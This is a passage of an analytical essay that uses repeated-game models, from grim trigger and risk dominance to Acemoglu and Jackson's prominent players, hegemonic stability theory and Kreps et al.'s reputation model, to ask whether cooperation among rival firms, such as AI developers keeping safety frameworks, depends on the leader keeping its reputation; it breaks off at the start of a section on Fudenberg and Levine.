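# Starting and Sustaining Cooperation among Rival Firms: Does the Leader's Reputation Have to Last?

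## What it means to start cooperation and to keep it going

Rival firms sometimes all give up an advantage that each of them could take, on the understanding that the others will do the same. Petrol stations hold a price that any one of them could undercut, and AI developers hold back a new model for safety tests that a competitor could skip. Economists have mostly studied this kind of cooperation in cartels, where it harms customers, but firms face the same kind of incentives when cooperation benefits the public. Often one firm, the leader, cooperates first and visibly, before it knows whether anyone will follow. If the others follow, cooperation becomes a norm, which may or may not still depend on the leader.

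Suppose one AI developer adopts an expensive safeguard and its rivals copy it. A few years later the first developer weakens its own promise, explaining that it cannot bear the cost alone. Must the norm now fail? Something close to this has happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework (a policy on which safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous) in 2023, and 11 other companies adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This worry is reasonable, but we need an argument to show that the rivals' conduct depends on the leader keeping its promise, because they have their own profits to consider and can watch one another.

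### Two firms and one safeguard

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms each choose whether to keep a safeguard (cooperate) or drop it (defect), without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one firm's payoffs, and the other firm's are symmetric.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

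T is the temptation to defect on a cooperating rival, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" of the firm that cooperates alone. A firm earns more by defecting whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. So both firms defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) defines a prisoner's dilemma as any game with payoffs T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S, which holds here (6 against 5), so that the firms cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

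When the game is repeated, a firm that defects today can lose something tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that the rivalry will continue, has a δ of 0.72. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that if the chance of ending is constant, the game looks the same however long it has run. If the firms know which round is the last, both will defect in it because nothing follows. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

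Now let both firms play grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. A firm that keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A firm that defects earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

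With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9, so the firm cooperates. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the firm defects. The threat is also credible, because once a rival will always defect, defecting in return earns 1 a round and cooperating earns nothing.

The formula omits two things, and both omissions matter for the developer's case. The first is which firm cooperated first. If the leader drops its safeguard, firms that play grim trigger will drop theirs, but they would do the same if the smallest member of the group had defected. The second is S, the payoff to a firm that cooperates alone. S does not affect whether established cooperation holds, but it matters a good deal to a firm deciding whether to go first, because that firm runs the strategic risk of cooperating while the other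 side does not.

### Reaching an outcome and staying there

When δ is at least 1/2, two firms that both play grim trigger have no reason to change. Neither do two firms that both always defect, since cooperating alone only costs money. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and the folk theorem shows that there are many others. Rasmusen remarks that among players who are patient enough, eternal cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can "practically anything else".

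Starting cooperation and sustaining it are two problems. Initiation is the move by rivals from not cooperating to cooperating, and it depends on which of the possible outcomes the firms reach. Sustainment is the continuation of cooperation once it exists, and it depends on whether any firm gains by leaving. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, draw nearly the same distinction for cartels, between initiating an arrangement and implementing it, and observe that folk theorems do not explain initiation.

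In laboratory experiments, people start cooperating more often when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but about half still do not. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation when the payoffs and δ allowed it as an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when they did not.

Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, model how cooperation starts. Each firm is either patient, with δ above the threshold, or myopic, and does not know which type its rival is. Myopic firms never cooperate. A patient firm wants to cooperate but prefers that its rival do so first, because the first mover may be exploited for a round. Each round in which neither firm moves makes both less confident that the other is patient. Suppose a firm believes there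 is a 50% chance that its rival is patient, and that a patient rival would move first half the time. If the rival does nothing for one round, Bayes' rule lowers that 50% to one third. As the wait continues, the probability that cooperation begins in the next round keeps falling but never reaches zero, and two patient firms may wait forever.

Once a firm moves, its rival knows it is patient. A patient rival follows, and grim trigger then sustains cooperation. Beliefs about the other firm's type help get cooperation started. But the model fixes each firm's type permanently, so no firm has to wonder whether the leader has changed. Rivals of a developer with new investors or new management might have reason to wonder.

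Scholars of norms outside economics make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates the reasons a norm emerged from the reasons it persists. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that norms among states have a life cycle in which different motives dominate at different stages. Advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote a norm early on, and once a critical mass has accepted it, agreement often spreads widely. Both accounts make it unsafe to infer that a leader who was important at the beginning is still important later, though neither establishes whether the leader becomes dispensable.

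Starting and sustaining cooperation are somewhat harder to tell apart when commitments have to be renewed. Under grim trigger, firms repeat one action for ever, but a safeguard for this year's AI models may be useless for next year's. When a commitment lapses or needs revision, the firms are trying to sustain cooperation, but they must again settle on one of several possible outcomes.

### What a leader can lose

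People say that a firm which breaks its word has lost its reputation, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In game theory, a player's reputation is what its opponents believe about its type (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). A type is a disposition. The player may weigh its long-run interest afresh each round, or it may be a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule regardless of its short-term interest. From here on, "reputation" has this meaning. Reputation plays no part in the grim-trigger calculation above, because each firm knows the other's payoffs and patience from the outset and so has nothing to learn about the other's type.

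Grim trigger depends on a record of past conduct, since a firm has to know whether anyone has defected, though it need not know why. Rivals also use a firm's record to infer its type, but they cannot always infer much. If a developer keeps a promise for two years when doing so requires no sacrifice, it has a clean record, but its rivals have learned very little about its type. Abandoning a promise that nobody could have kept spoils a developer's record, but may not change anyone's view of the developer. Weakening a promise is also different from defecting. A firm can withdraw a pledge about future safeguards while leaving its present ones in place, as Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did. Its rivals must then decide whether they have seen a defection or a warning of one.

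Outside standing is a firm's good name with customers, recruits, investors and governments. Rasmusen sets out a model from the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which customers cannot judge quality before they buy, and never return to a firm that has sold them a bad product. A good product costs c per unit to make, and a bad one costs nothing. Cheating brings in the whole price p once, while honesty brings in p − c in every period. If the firm discounts the future at rate r, honesty pays when p ≥ (1 + r)c, so at a cost of 100 and a rate of 10 per cent the price must be at least 110. Only customers punish cheating in this model. A developer might keep a safeguard for the same reason, even with no norm among rivals, and one competitor's disgrace would not change its calculation.

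Part of the disagreement about leaders is over what "reputation" means. Rasmusen notes that economists model it in two ways: a firm may behave well because it would lose if caught behaving badly, or it may have shown that it would behave well regardless. In the first sense, grim trigger is itself a kind of reputation mechanism, and "the leader must keep its reputation" means little more than that the leader must keep cooperating. The claim is more substantial if reputation refers to the leader's type, because it then means that followers would stop cooperating if they came to think worse of the leader's motives, even if the leader kept cooperating.

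A leader may also have the continuing job of announcing the next step. In the model of *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, all the firms know that they will match any price rise, but not who will lead or at what price. They raise prices, but not to the best price they could have sustained together. Regular announcements remove some of this uncertainty, even if rivals think the leader is a cynic, provided they expect each other to follow. If the leader leaves and cooperation falters, another announcer, such as a trade association, may be able to restore it.

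### What else could hold a norm in place

Reciprocity is the obvious candidate for keeping cooperation going. Under conditional cooperation, a firm cooperates as long as the others do and stops when they stop. Grim trigger is the harshest form. Tit-for-tat is milder, since a firm cooperates at first and then copies its rival's previous move. However, one lapse can set off repeated retaliation, with two tit-for-tat players alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. With these payoffs, a firm whose δ exceeds 2/3 would rather overlook a single defection than retaliate. This forgiveness helps a norm whose leader has defected once, but a rival that expects it has less to fear from defecting.

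Shared expectations can also sustain cooperation among firms that never calculate a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think they should (a normative expectation). A leader's lapse could damage either expectation, but if eleven firms still comply, each of them can see ten others doing so.

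All of this requires that firms can see what the others do. Green and colleagues follow the economist George Stigler in treating secret price cuts as the central problem of a cartel, and they describe how colluding firms set up structures to collect information and enforce compliance. A third party can monitor the firms instead, in which case each firm needs to trust the monitor more than it needs to trust the leader.

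Law changes the payoffs themselves. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) includes legal and coercive enforcement among the ways to support cooperation in large groups. In the two-firm game, any fine above 2 for each defection makes cooperating the better choice in every round, whatever δ is and whatever anyone believes. Voluntary norms sometimes become law. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among measures that require developers to publish the kind of framework the company had first adopted voluntarily. Once a norm is law, it no longer depends on the leader, though it is no longer voluntary either.

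### How one could tell

The most direct way to test whether followers rely on the leader's reputation is to damage that reputation and hold everything else constant. If they stop cooperating, even though the leader still cooperates and they can still see one another's conduct, they were relying on it. If they keep cooperating through a period when defecting would have been profitable, they were not. Markets almost never provide such a clean case, because a leader usually loses its reputation by defecting, and reciprocity alone then gives the others a reason to stop. It helps to compare a lapse by the leader with an equal lapse by another member of similar size. If the leader's lapse does more harm, something about the leader matters, either its reputation or its role in deciding the next step. If the harm is the same, reciprocity explains it well enough.

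Incentives can also change at the same time as the leader's reputation. Suppose mutual defection becomes less painful, so that P rises from 1 to 2. The threshold for δ then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so a firm with a δ of 0.6 that used to cooperate now leaves. If the leader embarrassed itself that month, observers will blame the embarrassment for the firm's departure.

Experimenters have more control. They can study reputation by varying whether others can observe a player's conduct, and people cooperate more when others can, as Perc, Jordan and colleagues explain in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). Hiding conduct from everyone, including the player's partner, would disable grim trigger as well as reputation, so the better design lets partners see each other's moves within a game and wipes the record when they change partners. Even then, a player can form a view of its partner's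 type during the game. A known last round can also help distinguish reciprocity from reputation. With a known last round, reciprocity between fully informed, self-interested players should unravel from the start. But Wolitzky describes how a small chance that each player is committed to tit-for-tat keeps both cooperating until the last few rounds.

Conduct alone can mislead us about whether a norm has survived. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the evidence for a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and look for that evidence in the justifications people offer. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea but explained why, which they read as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against mines. By the same reasoning, a developer that weakens a safeguard and defends the decision at length shows more sign of recognising a norm than one that drops the safeguard and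 sees no need to comment.

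## Models in which cooperation outlasts the leader's reputation

Two firms with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.55 can sustain cooperation under grim trigger, because the threshold is 1/2. But they may not start, because each risks cooperating alone and receiving S, a payoff that does not affect the threshold. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo criticize standard models of collusion for leaving out S too. When they include it, they find many combinations of payoffs and discount factors for which cooperation is an equilibrium but an implausible one, because defecting is so much safer.

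If firms can sustain more cooperation than they dare to start, a leader can help them start it and may be needed only temporarily. Economists and political scientists have both built models in which the leader's role is temporary.

### Strategic risk

Suppose each firm chooses one of two plans at the start, grim trigger or permanent defection. When δ = 0.55, the plans give a firm the following payoffs over the whole game.

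| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays grim trigger | 6.67 | 1.22 |
| Firm always defects | 6.22 | 2.22 |

The first column comes from the earlier formulas. In the second, a grim-trigger firm earns 0 once and then 1 a round, while a permanent defector earns 1 throughout. A firm now does best by choosing the same plan as its rival. Cooperating earns 0.44 more than defecting against a conditional cooperator, but 1 less against a defector.

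Let p be the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator. A firm should cooperate if 0.44p ≥ 1 − p, so p has to be at least 69%. In symbols, with all the payoffs multiplied by (1 − δ), the condition is

p[R − (1 − δ)T − δP] ≥ (1 − p)(1 − δ)(P − S).

In a symmetric game like this one, a plan is risk dominant if it does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either plan. Setting p = 1/2 gives

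R − (1 − δ)T − δP ≥ (1 − δ)(P − S).

The δP terms cancel, and rearranging what is left gives

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

With the standard payoffs, the risk-dominance threshold is (5 + 1 − 0 − 3)/5, or 3/5. Between 1/2 and 3/5, firms can sustain cooperation but take a serious risk in starting it. If the payoff from being cheated, S, fell from 0 to −1, the usual threshold would stay at 1/2 but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 2/3.

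Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also derive a critical discount factor above the usual one, using axioms about how players choose among equilibria. Their criterion predicted behaviour well in an experiment, but it may predict less well when players can talk first. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different critical discount factor for that case. Where the two criteria made different predictions, the cooperation he observed fitted his better.

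### What the first move buys

A leader can give rivals the confidence they lack by cooperating first. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is a conditional cooperator, and that an opportunist would make the same opening gesture one time in five. After seeing the gesture, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. This is above 69%, so the rival follows.

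By going first, the leader earns 0 in the opening round instead of 1. If the rival follows in the next round, the leader's total is 0.55 × 6.67, or 3.67, compared with 2.22 if both firms had defected for ever. But if the rival takes two rounds to follow, the total falls to 2.02, which is less than the leader would have earned from mutual defection. A leader this impatient therefore gains from going first only if others respond quickly. If it plans to give up after one round without a follower, the chance of being followed must be at least 41% for going first to be worthwhile.

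Once both firms are cooperating, each earns 6.67 by continuing and 6.22 by defecting. Cooperation can last even if the leader turns out to be an opportunist, because an opportunist with these payoffs would also rather continue, as long as it expects its rival to retaliate.

The 69% requirement applies in every round. Under grim trigger each round looks like the one before, so a firm that comes to doubt its rival faces the same calculation as at the start. If a scandal leaves a firm only 60% confident that the leader will keep cooperating, the firm should leave at δ = 0.55 but stay at δ = 0.8, where the required confidence is only 14%. So the leader's reputation can still matter in the risky zone between 1/2 and 3/5, and it matters much less among patient firms. Even in the risky zone, it matters only as evidence of what the leader will do next, so a scandal that makes the leader look cynical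 should change nothing if everyone still expects it to cooperate.

A firm needs more confidence in each rival when it has more rivals. Suppose it has five, and one defector spoils the outcome for all, as one careless developer might if its accident discredited the whole industry. The firm needs to be 69% confident that all five will cooperate. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 93% confidence in each, since 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.69. With eleven rivals, it needs 97% confidence in each.

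Assuming that the five decide independently is probably too pessimistic. If all five watch the same leader and either all follow it or all hold back, 69% is enough. This is a reason to think a conspicuous leader helps more in a large group than in a pair.

Once cooperation is under way, a firm that is 95% confident in each of four rivals will stop cooperating if its confidence in the fifth drops below 85%, whether or not the fifth is the leader.

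### A leader who acts once

*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) studies leaders who act once and then leave. One example is George Washington, who refused to be considered for a third term and so helped establish that American presidents serve for a limited time.

In their model one player is born in each period and lives for two. Each player deals with its predecessor and then with its successor, but it chooses only once, between a cooperative action called High and an uncooperative one called Low. Two players who both choose High earn β each. A player who chooses High against Low loses α, and choosing Low always earns 0. A player puts weight λ on its dealings with its successor and 1 − λ on those with its predecessor, so it chooses High if

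(1 − λ) × Pr(predecessor chose High) + λ × Pr(successor will choose High) ≥ γ,

where γ = α/(α + β). The successor's probability assumes that the player itself chooses High.

γ is the confidence that a player needs before it will cooperate. The choice between grim trigger and permanent defection has the same structure. At δ = 0.55, α is 1 and β is 0.44, which makes γ the same 69% as before.

Each player gets a noisy signal of what its predecessor did, and no signal about ordinary players further back. With small probability π a player is a commitment type that always chooses High, and with the same probability it is one that always chooses Low, so a bad signal may be noise or a real defection. Each player also has a small probability q of being "prominent", which means all later players see its choice perfectly. The model can have several equilibria, and Acemoglu and Jackson focus on the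 most cooperative one.

A simplified example shows how a prominent player's choice can sustain cooperation. Suppose π is 5%, λ is 1/2, and signals are good or bad and correct nine times in ten. (In the actual model they vary continuously.) The last prominent player chose High, and a later player gets a bad signal about its predecessor. Since 95% of players have been choosing High, Bayes' rule still gives a 68% chance that the predecessor did. The successor has a 95% chance of choosing High. The average is 81%, which is above 69%, so the player cooperates despite the bad signal.

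Now suppose the last prominent player chose Low. Even after a good signal, a player sees only a 32% chance that its predecessor chose High. If it puts the chance that its successor will choose High at 95%, the maximum possible, the average is 64%, and it chooses Low. The payoffs and the quality of information are the same in both cases, which differ only in what one prominent player did, possibly a long time ago.

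In this example, the High norm lasts until a prominent player committed to Low appears. If one player in ten is prominent, the chance of this is 0.5% per generation, so the norm lasts 200 generations on average. A prominent player who is merely self-interested has no reason to break it.

Acemoglu and Jackson note that in the equilibria they study, it does not matter whether the prominent player was committed to its action or chose it out of self-interest. Later players rely on the choice itself and on knowing that everyone else saw it, not on the leader's reputation.

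### How the leader's effect fades

The norm is less secure when players care mainly about the past. If λ is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, players care only about their predecessors. A bad signal then leaves a player 68% confident, but it needs to be 69% confident, so it chooses Low.

The first player after the leader knows that the leader chose High, and follows unless it is committed to Low. The second player can't rule out that the first was committed to Low, so it defects if it gets a bad signal. The third has to allow for both a committed defector and a predecessor who defected after a bad signal. The probability of High therefore falls from 95% for the first player to 82%, 73%, 67% and 62% for the next four, and eventually settles at about 50%. Acemoglu and Jackson call this decline "reversion". When players also care about their successors, there is further downward pressure,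 because each player realises that a pessimistic successor may mistake its High for a Low.

Reversion also works in the other direction, since cooperation can recover gradually after a prominent Low as players become more hopeful about their predecessors. In both directions, the leader's influence wears off because information about ordinary players is poor, which can happen without anyone revising their opinion of the leader.

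Better information can hurt cooperation here. If signals were correct 99 times in 100, a player who saw a bad one would be only 16% confident in its predecessor. With λ back at 1/2, the average would be 56%, and the player would defect. Players in this model have no temptation to exploit a cooperator, so sharper signals deter nobody. They mostly expose the few committed defectors, and players who learn that they face one stop cooperating.

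A prominent player can also move a group out of a Low norm, if the risk is not too great. At δ = 0.57, a player needs an average confidence of 61% to choose High. An ordinary player that gets a good signal about its predecessor falls short of this. Its successor may receive a misleading signal, so the chance that the successor cooperates is at most 86%, and the average of 32% and 86% is only 59%. A prominent player in the same position can count on a 95% chance, because its successor will see exactly what it did and will know that later players saw it too. Its average is 64%, so it chooses High and the norm changes.

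Acemoglu and Jackson find that a player whom everybody sees is at least as willing to cooperate as one whom only its successor sees clearly, and sometimes more willing. Visibility can help even when it comes late. A successor that gets only a noisy signal has more reason to cooperate if all later players will learn the truth, because it expects them to coordinate on High. For firms, this suggests that a leader should make its commitment easy for future entrants, as well as current rivals, to find and understand.

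A public amnesty may partly serve the same purpose. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Jackson (2011) consider players who keep choosing Low because they would be punished for their past conduct anyway. Forgiving the past can make it worthwhile for these players to switch. In a VoxEU column, Acemoglu and Jackson add that an amnesty works only if people widely understand and believe it, since it has to change what they expect of one another.

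### How well the model fits rival firms

Firms that are tempted to exploit one another are a harder case. Acemoglu and Jackson extend their analysis to the prisoner's dilemma and find that cooperation is possible if signals are precise enough and players care enough about their successors. But players must then defect after bad signals. No equilibrium has them all cooperating regardless of what they see, so a leader's example cannot replace monitoring.

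Their results carry over fairly directly if the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, is no larger than the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition, since the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The model therefore fits our two firms only if grim trigger, or something like it, has already turned their rivalry into a coordination problem.

This model's result for large groups is also more optimistic than that of the calculation with five rivals. With five players in each generation, a bad signal about one reveals little about the other four, so average confidence after a bad signal rises from 81% to 92%, assuming that a prominent player brings its whole generation along. The results differ because a defector in this model harms only the players who deal with it, whereas in the earlier example it ruined the outcome for everyone. How sturdy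 a norm among many firms is depends a lot on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

A real leader usually stays in the market and can later stop cooperating. In the model, each player moves only once, so the nearest equivalent is a new prominent player choosing Low. With the numbers above, that would end the norm, as would an equally visible defection by any other firm. The norm therefore does not need the leader's good reputation, but it does need the most closely watched firms, which often include the leader, to keep cooperating.

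### When a dominant power declines

Political scientists took up a similar question when the economic dominance of the United States weakened in the 1970s. The United States had led other countries in setting up the postwar arrangements for money and trade, and some theorists expected cooperation to decline with its power. Their view is called hegemonic stability theory, where a hegemon is a state that dominates the others.

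Charles Kindleberger, an economist at MIT, made the classic case for a lasting leader in *The World in Depression* (1973). He concluded that "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer" (quoted by the Independent Institute). The stabiliser has to keep its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, lend abroad when trade slumps, and act as lender of last resort in a crisis. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the argument, Britain had turned away from this role by the early 1930s to protect sterling and jobs at home, and the United States was unwilling to take it on.

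Kindleberger's leader has to do much more than Acemoglu and Jackson's. Setting an example once would not be enough, because it has to keep paying for things that benefit everyone, and pay most in a crisis, when others are least willing to. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, describe a version of the theory in which all countries would gain from an open and stable economy but cannot achieve it without a hegemon. In another version, the hegemon promotes openness because it gains income and power from it, and uses its strength to entice or compel other countries.

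Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepts that a hegemon can be important, even crucial, at the beginning, but argues that international regimes, meaning the rules and shared expectations that govern an area of relations between states, are easier to maintain than to create. Before a regime exists, governments know little about each other's intentions and find agreements hard to negotiate. Once it exists, officials meet regularly and learn what their counterparts are likely to do, which makes the next agreement easier to reach. Governments have also already done the work of building the regime. They may keep one that none of them would choose today, because replacing it would take more effort than the improvement is worth.

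Keohane supports this with a model of oligopoly by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which firms communicate more when they cooperate and cooperate more when they communicate. The model has one equilibrium with a lot of cooperation and another with little. Conditions have to be much better to move firms to the cooperative equilibrium than to keep them there. The same is true in the two-firm game. Firms that are only 50% confident in each other will not start cooperating until δ reaches 0.6, but once they are 95% confident, they will continue until δ falls to about 0.51.

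The history fits Keohane's argument reasonably well, at least up to 1984. The International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) outlived the American dominance that produced them, and cooperation did not collapse at once in the 1970s. However, Keohane himself expected a long lag between the hegemon's decline and any disruption of the regimes, so a decade of survival is also consistent with slow decay.

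We also may not learn much about a loss of reputation from a loss of power. A country can become poorer relative to its rivals without losing any of their trust. In the American case the two were somewhat mixed together. Keohane reports that the United States had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited its allies, and that Europeans had become less inclined to defer to it. The case is therefore relevant to a leader whose motives have come into doubt, but it is far from a clean test.

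Keohane's theory still relies on reputation, but on every member's rather than the leader's in particular. He thinks retaliation alone is too weak to hold a regime together, because punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, so each government would prefer that another did it. Governments had invoked GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. But a government that breaks its word will find it harder to make future agreements, including on other subjects. If it protects its nut and bolt makers, it may have more trouble opening foreign markets to its semiconductors. Each member therefore has a reason to comply even if the founder has lost interest.

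Keohane argues that a few strong states can then do the expensive jobs on Kindleberger's list together if they watch one another and make their own contributions depend on the others'. Suppose that stabilising the economy costs 12 a year. A hegemon that gains 15 from it will pay the full 12. If its gain shrinks to 5, it will stop, but three countries that each gain 5 could pay 4 each and still be better off. None of them can safely leave the other two to pay, because those two would stop as well rather than spend 12 to gain 10.

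Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argues that the case for a single leader depends on assuming that collective action is impossible. He uses simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline may leave the group better off overall and distribute the benefits more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, think Snidal defends this conclusion badly, but they support it with a different model. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists three assumptions of hegemonic stability theory that critics had challenged, which concern small groups, free trade and public goods.

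These arguments show that a group can replace a leader, not that it will. In the example, each of the three countries has to believe that the other two will pay, so the strategic risk of starting cooperation returns at the handover. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that powerful countries can act together as a stabiliser only if they have an institution that shapes their behaviour and makes collaboration possible. I think the disagreement with Kindleberger is largely about what the leader has to do. If a firm only had to show that cooperation was possible, its rivals can probably carry on without it, but if it was also paying for the industry's shared testing, someone else has to take over those payments.

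### What has to stay in place

All these models require players to learn something about each other's conduct, and grim trigger requires them to learn quite a lot. At δ = 0.55, a firm with an 18% chance of hiding a defection will be tempted to defect. False alarms can also make defection the better choice. If there is a 10% chance each round that one firm wrongly concludes that the other has defected, cooperation is worth 6.18 instead of 6.67, which is less than the 6.22 from defecting. More patient firms can tolerate more error. At δ = 0.8, with the same rate of false alarms, cooperation is worth about 12, compared with 9 for defecting.

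For cooperation to last, firms also have to expect to keep meeting. If a firm with a discount factor of δ = 0.55 comes to think the rivalry is less likely to continue, perhaps because one competitor seems about to win outright, its δ may fall below 1/2. It should then defect, even if the leader's reputation is spotless.

Finally, the firms have to agree on what counts as defection. This is simple in the models, which have two actions that everybody can in principle tell apart. Acemoglu and Jackson allow for mistakes about what a prominent player did, and their norms survive if the mistakes are rare enough and every later player makes the same one. Real firms may interpret the same event differently. Suppose a leader replaces an old safeguard with one it considers better, and a rival sees only that the old one has gone. The rival retaliates, and cooperation ends although both firms wanted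 it to continue. Keohane argues that rules limit such conflicts by clarifying which behaviour is legitimate, but somebody has to write the rules and update them when the safeguards change.

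## Models in which the leader's reputation must be kept up

The leader in Acemoglu and Jackson's model can set an example and leave, partly because another generation always follows. When a rivalry has an end date, or the leader knows things that its followers do not, the leader may have to keep up its reputation, or keep convincing its followers, for as long as cooperation lasts.

### A known last round

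Suppose two firms know they will compete for exactly 100 rounds, perhaps because a licence expires then. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both firms defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't be rewarded in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1, however patient the firms are. With the standard payoffs and no discounting, each firm earns 100 in total instead of the 300 it would have earned if both had cooperated in every round.

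In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found this result disturbing because people in experiments usually cooperate for a while. They restored cooperation by making one firm slightly unsure about the other. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is a commitment type that always plays tit-for-tat, and a 90% chance that it is an ordinary profit-maximising firm.

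The follower can cooperate until the leader defects, and then defect for good. If the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower earns 3 a round instead of 1, a gain of 200 over 100 rounds. If the leader is ordinary, the follower loses at most 1, in the one round when it cooperates and the leader defects. So on average this plan earns the follower at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 1 = 19.1 more than mutual defection in every round would.

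An ordinary leader that defects on a cooperating follower reveals that it is ordinary, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Both firms then defect in every remaining round. The leader earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, so it gains at most 4 over mutual defection. Kreps and colleagues' argument implies that with n rounds left, imitating tit-for-tat gains it at least 0.2(n − 2) − 8, which is more than 4 whenever n is above 62. An ordinary leader therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player until at most 62 rounds remain, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

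If the follower gives the tit-for-tat type a probability of q, the limit is 2 + 6/q rounds. At 1% it is 602 rounds, so a very small doubt is guaranteed to help only in a very long game. Kreps and colleagues show that, in the equilibria that are best for the two firms, neither firm defects before the last 3 + 6/q rounds, which is one round more than the limit. But these limits are loose. When the follower is certain that it faces tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defection in the last nine rounds, although the follower would defect only in the last one. Kreps and colleagues do not solve the closing rounds in full because play there is complicated.

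In these models, the leader's reputation sustains cooperation as well as starting it. If both firms learn in round 50 that the leader is ordinary, cooperation ends that round, even though the leader has never defected. The same discovery would not affect cooperation if the firms were playing grim trigger in a game with no known end.

The discovery does have to be public, though. Suppose the follower has found out that the leader is ordinary, but the leader isn't sure the follower knows. The leader keeps imitating tit-for-tat to try to fool the follower, and the follower pretends to be fooled because it profits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can still last until near the end. They also add further layers of doubt, in which the leader knows it has been found out but the follower doesn't know that the leader knows. So a memo that a rival reads in private may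 harm cooperation much less than the same memo read aloud at a public hearing.

What the reputation is for also matters. A leader that seemed certain to cooperate whatever happened would only invite exploitation. Kreps and colleagues also consider a firm that prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. If only one firm might have this preference, both defect throughout. The other firm will certainly defect in the last round, and a firm that wants only mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate alone. If each firm thinks the other might have the preference, cooperation can last almost to the end, but it can also fail to start.

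This sensitivity is a weakness of the theory. Wolitzky describes Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's result that a suitably chosen commitment type can support almost any payoffs better than those of mutual defection. Predicting what two firms will do therefore requires knowing which commitment type each suspects the other of being. Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat version in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

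Firms can also escape the unravelling without any reputation. The number of rounds is common knowledge if both firms know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds departs very slightly from being common knowledge. Few competitors have a last round that is common knowledge. The clearest candidates are those whose agreement has an expiry date and is not expected to be renewed.

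### A reputation with one-time customers

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, drop the last round and have a patient leader face a new opponent each round. Each opponent sees everything that happened before and cares only about the round they play.

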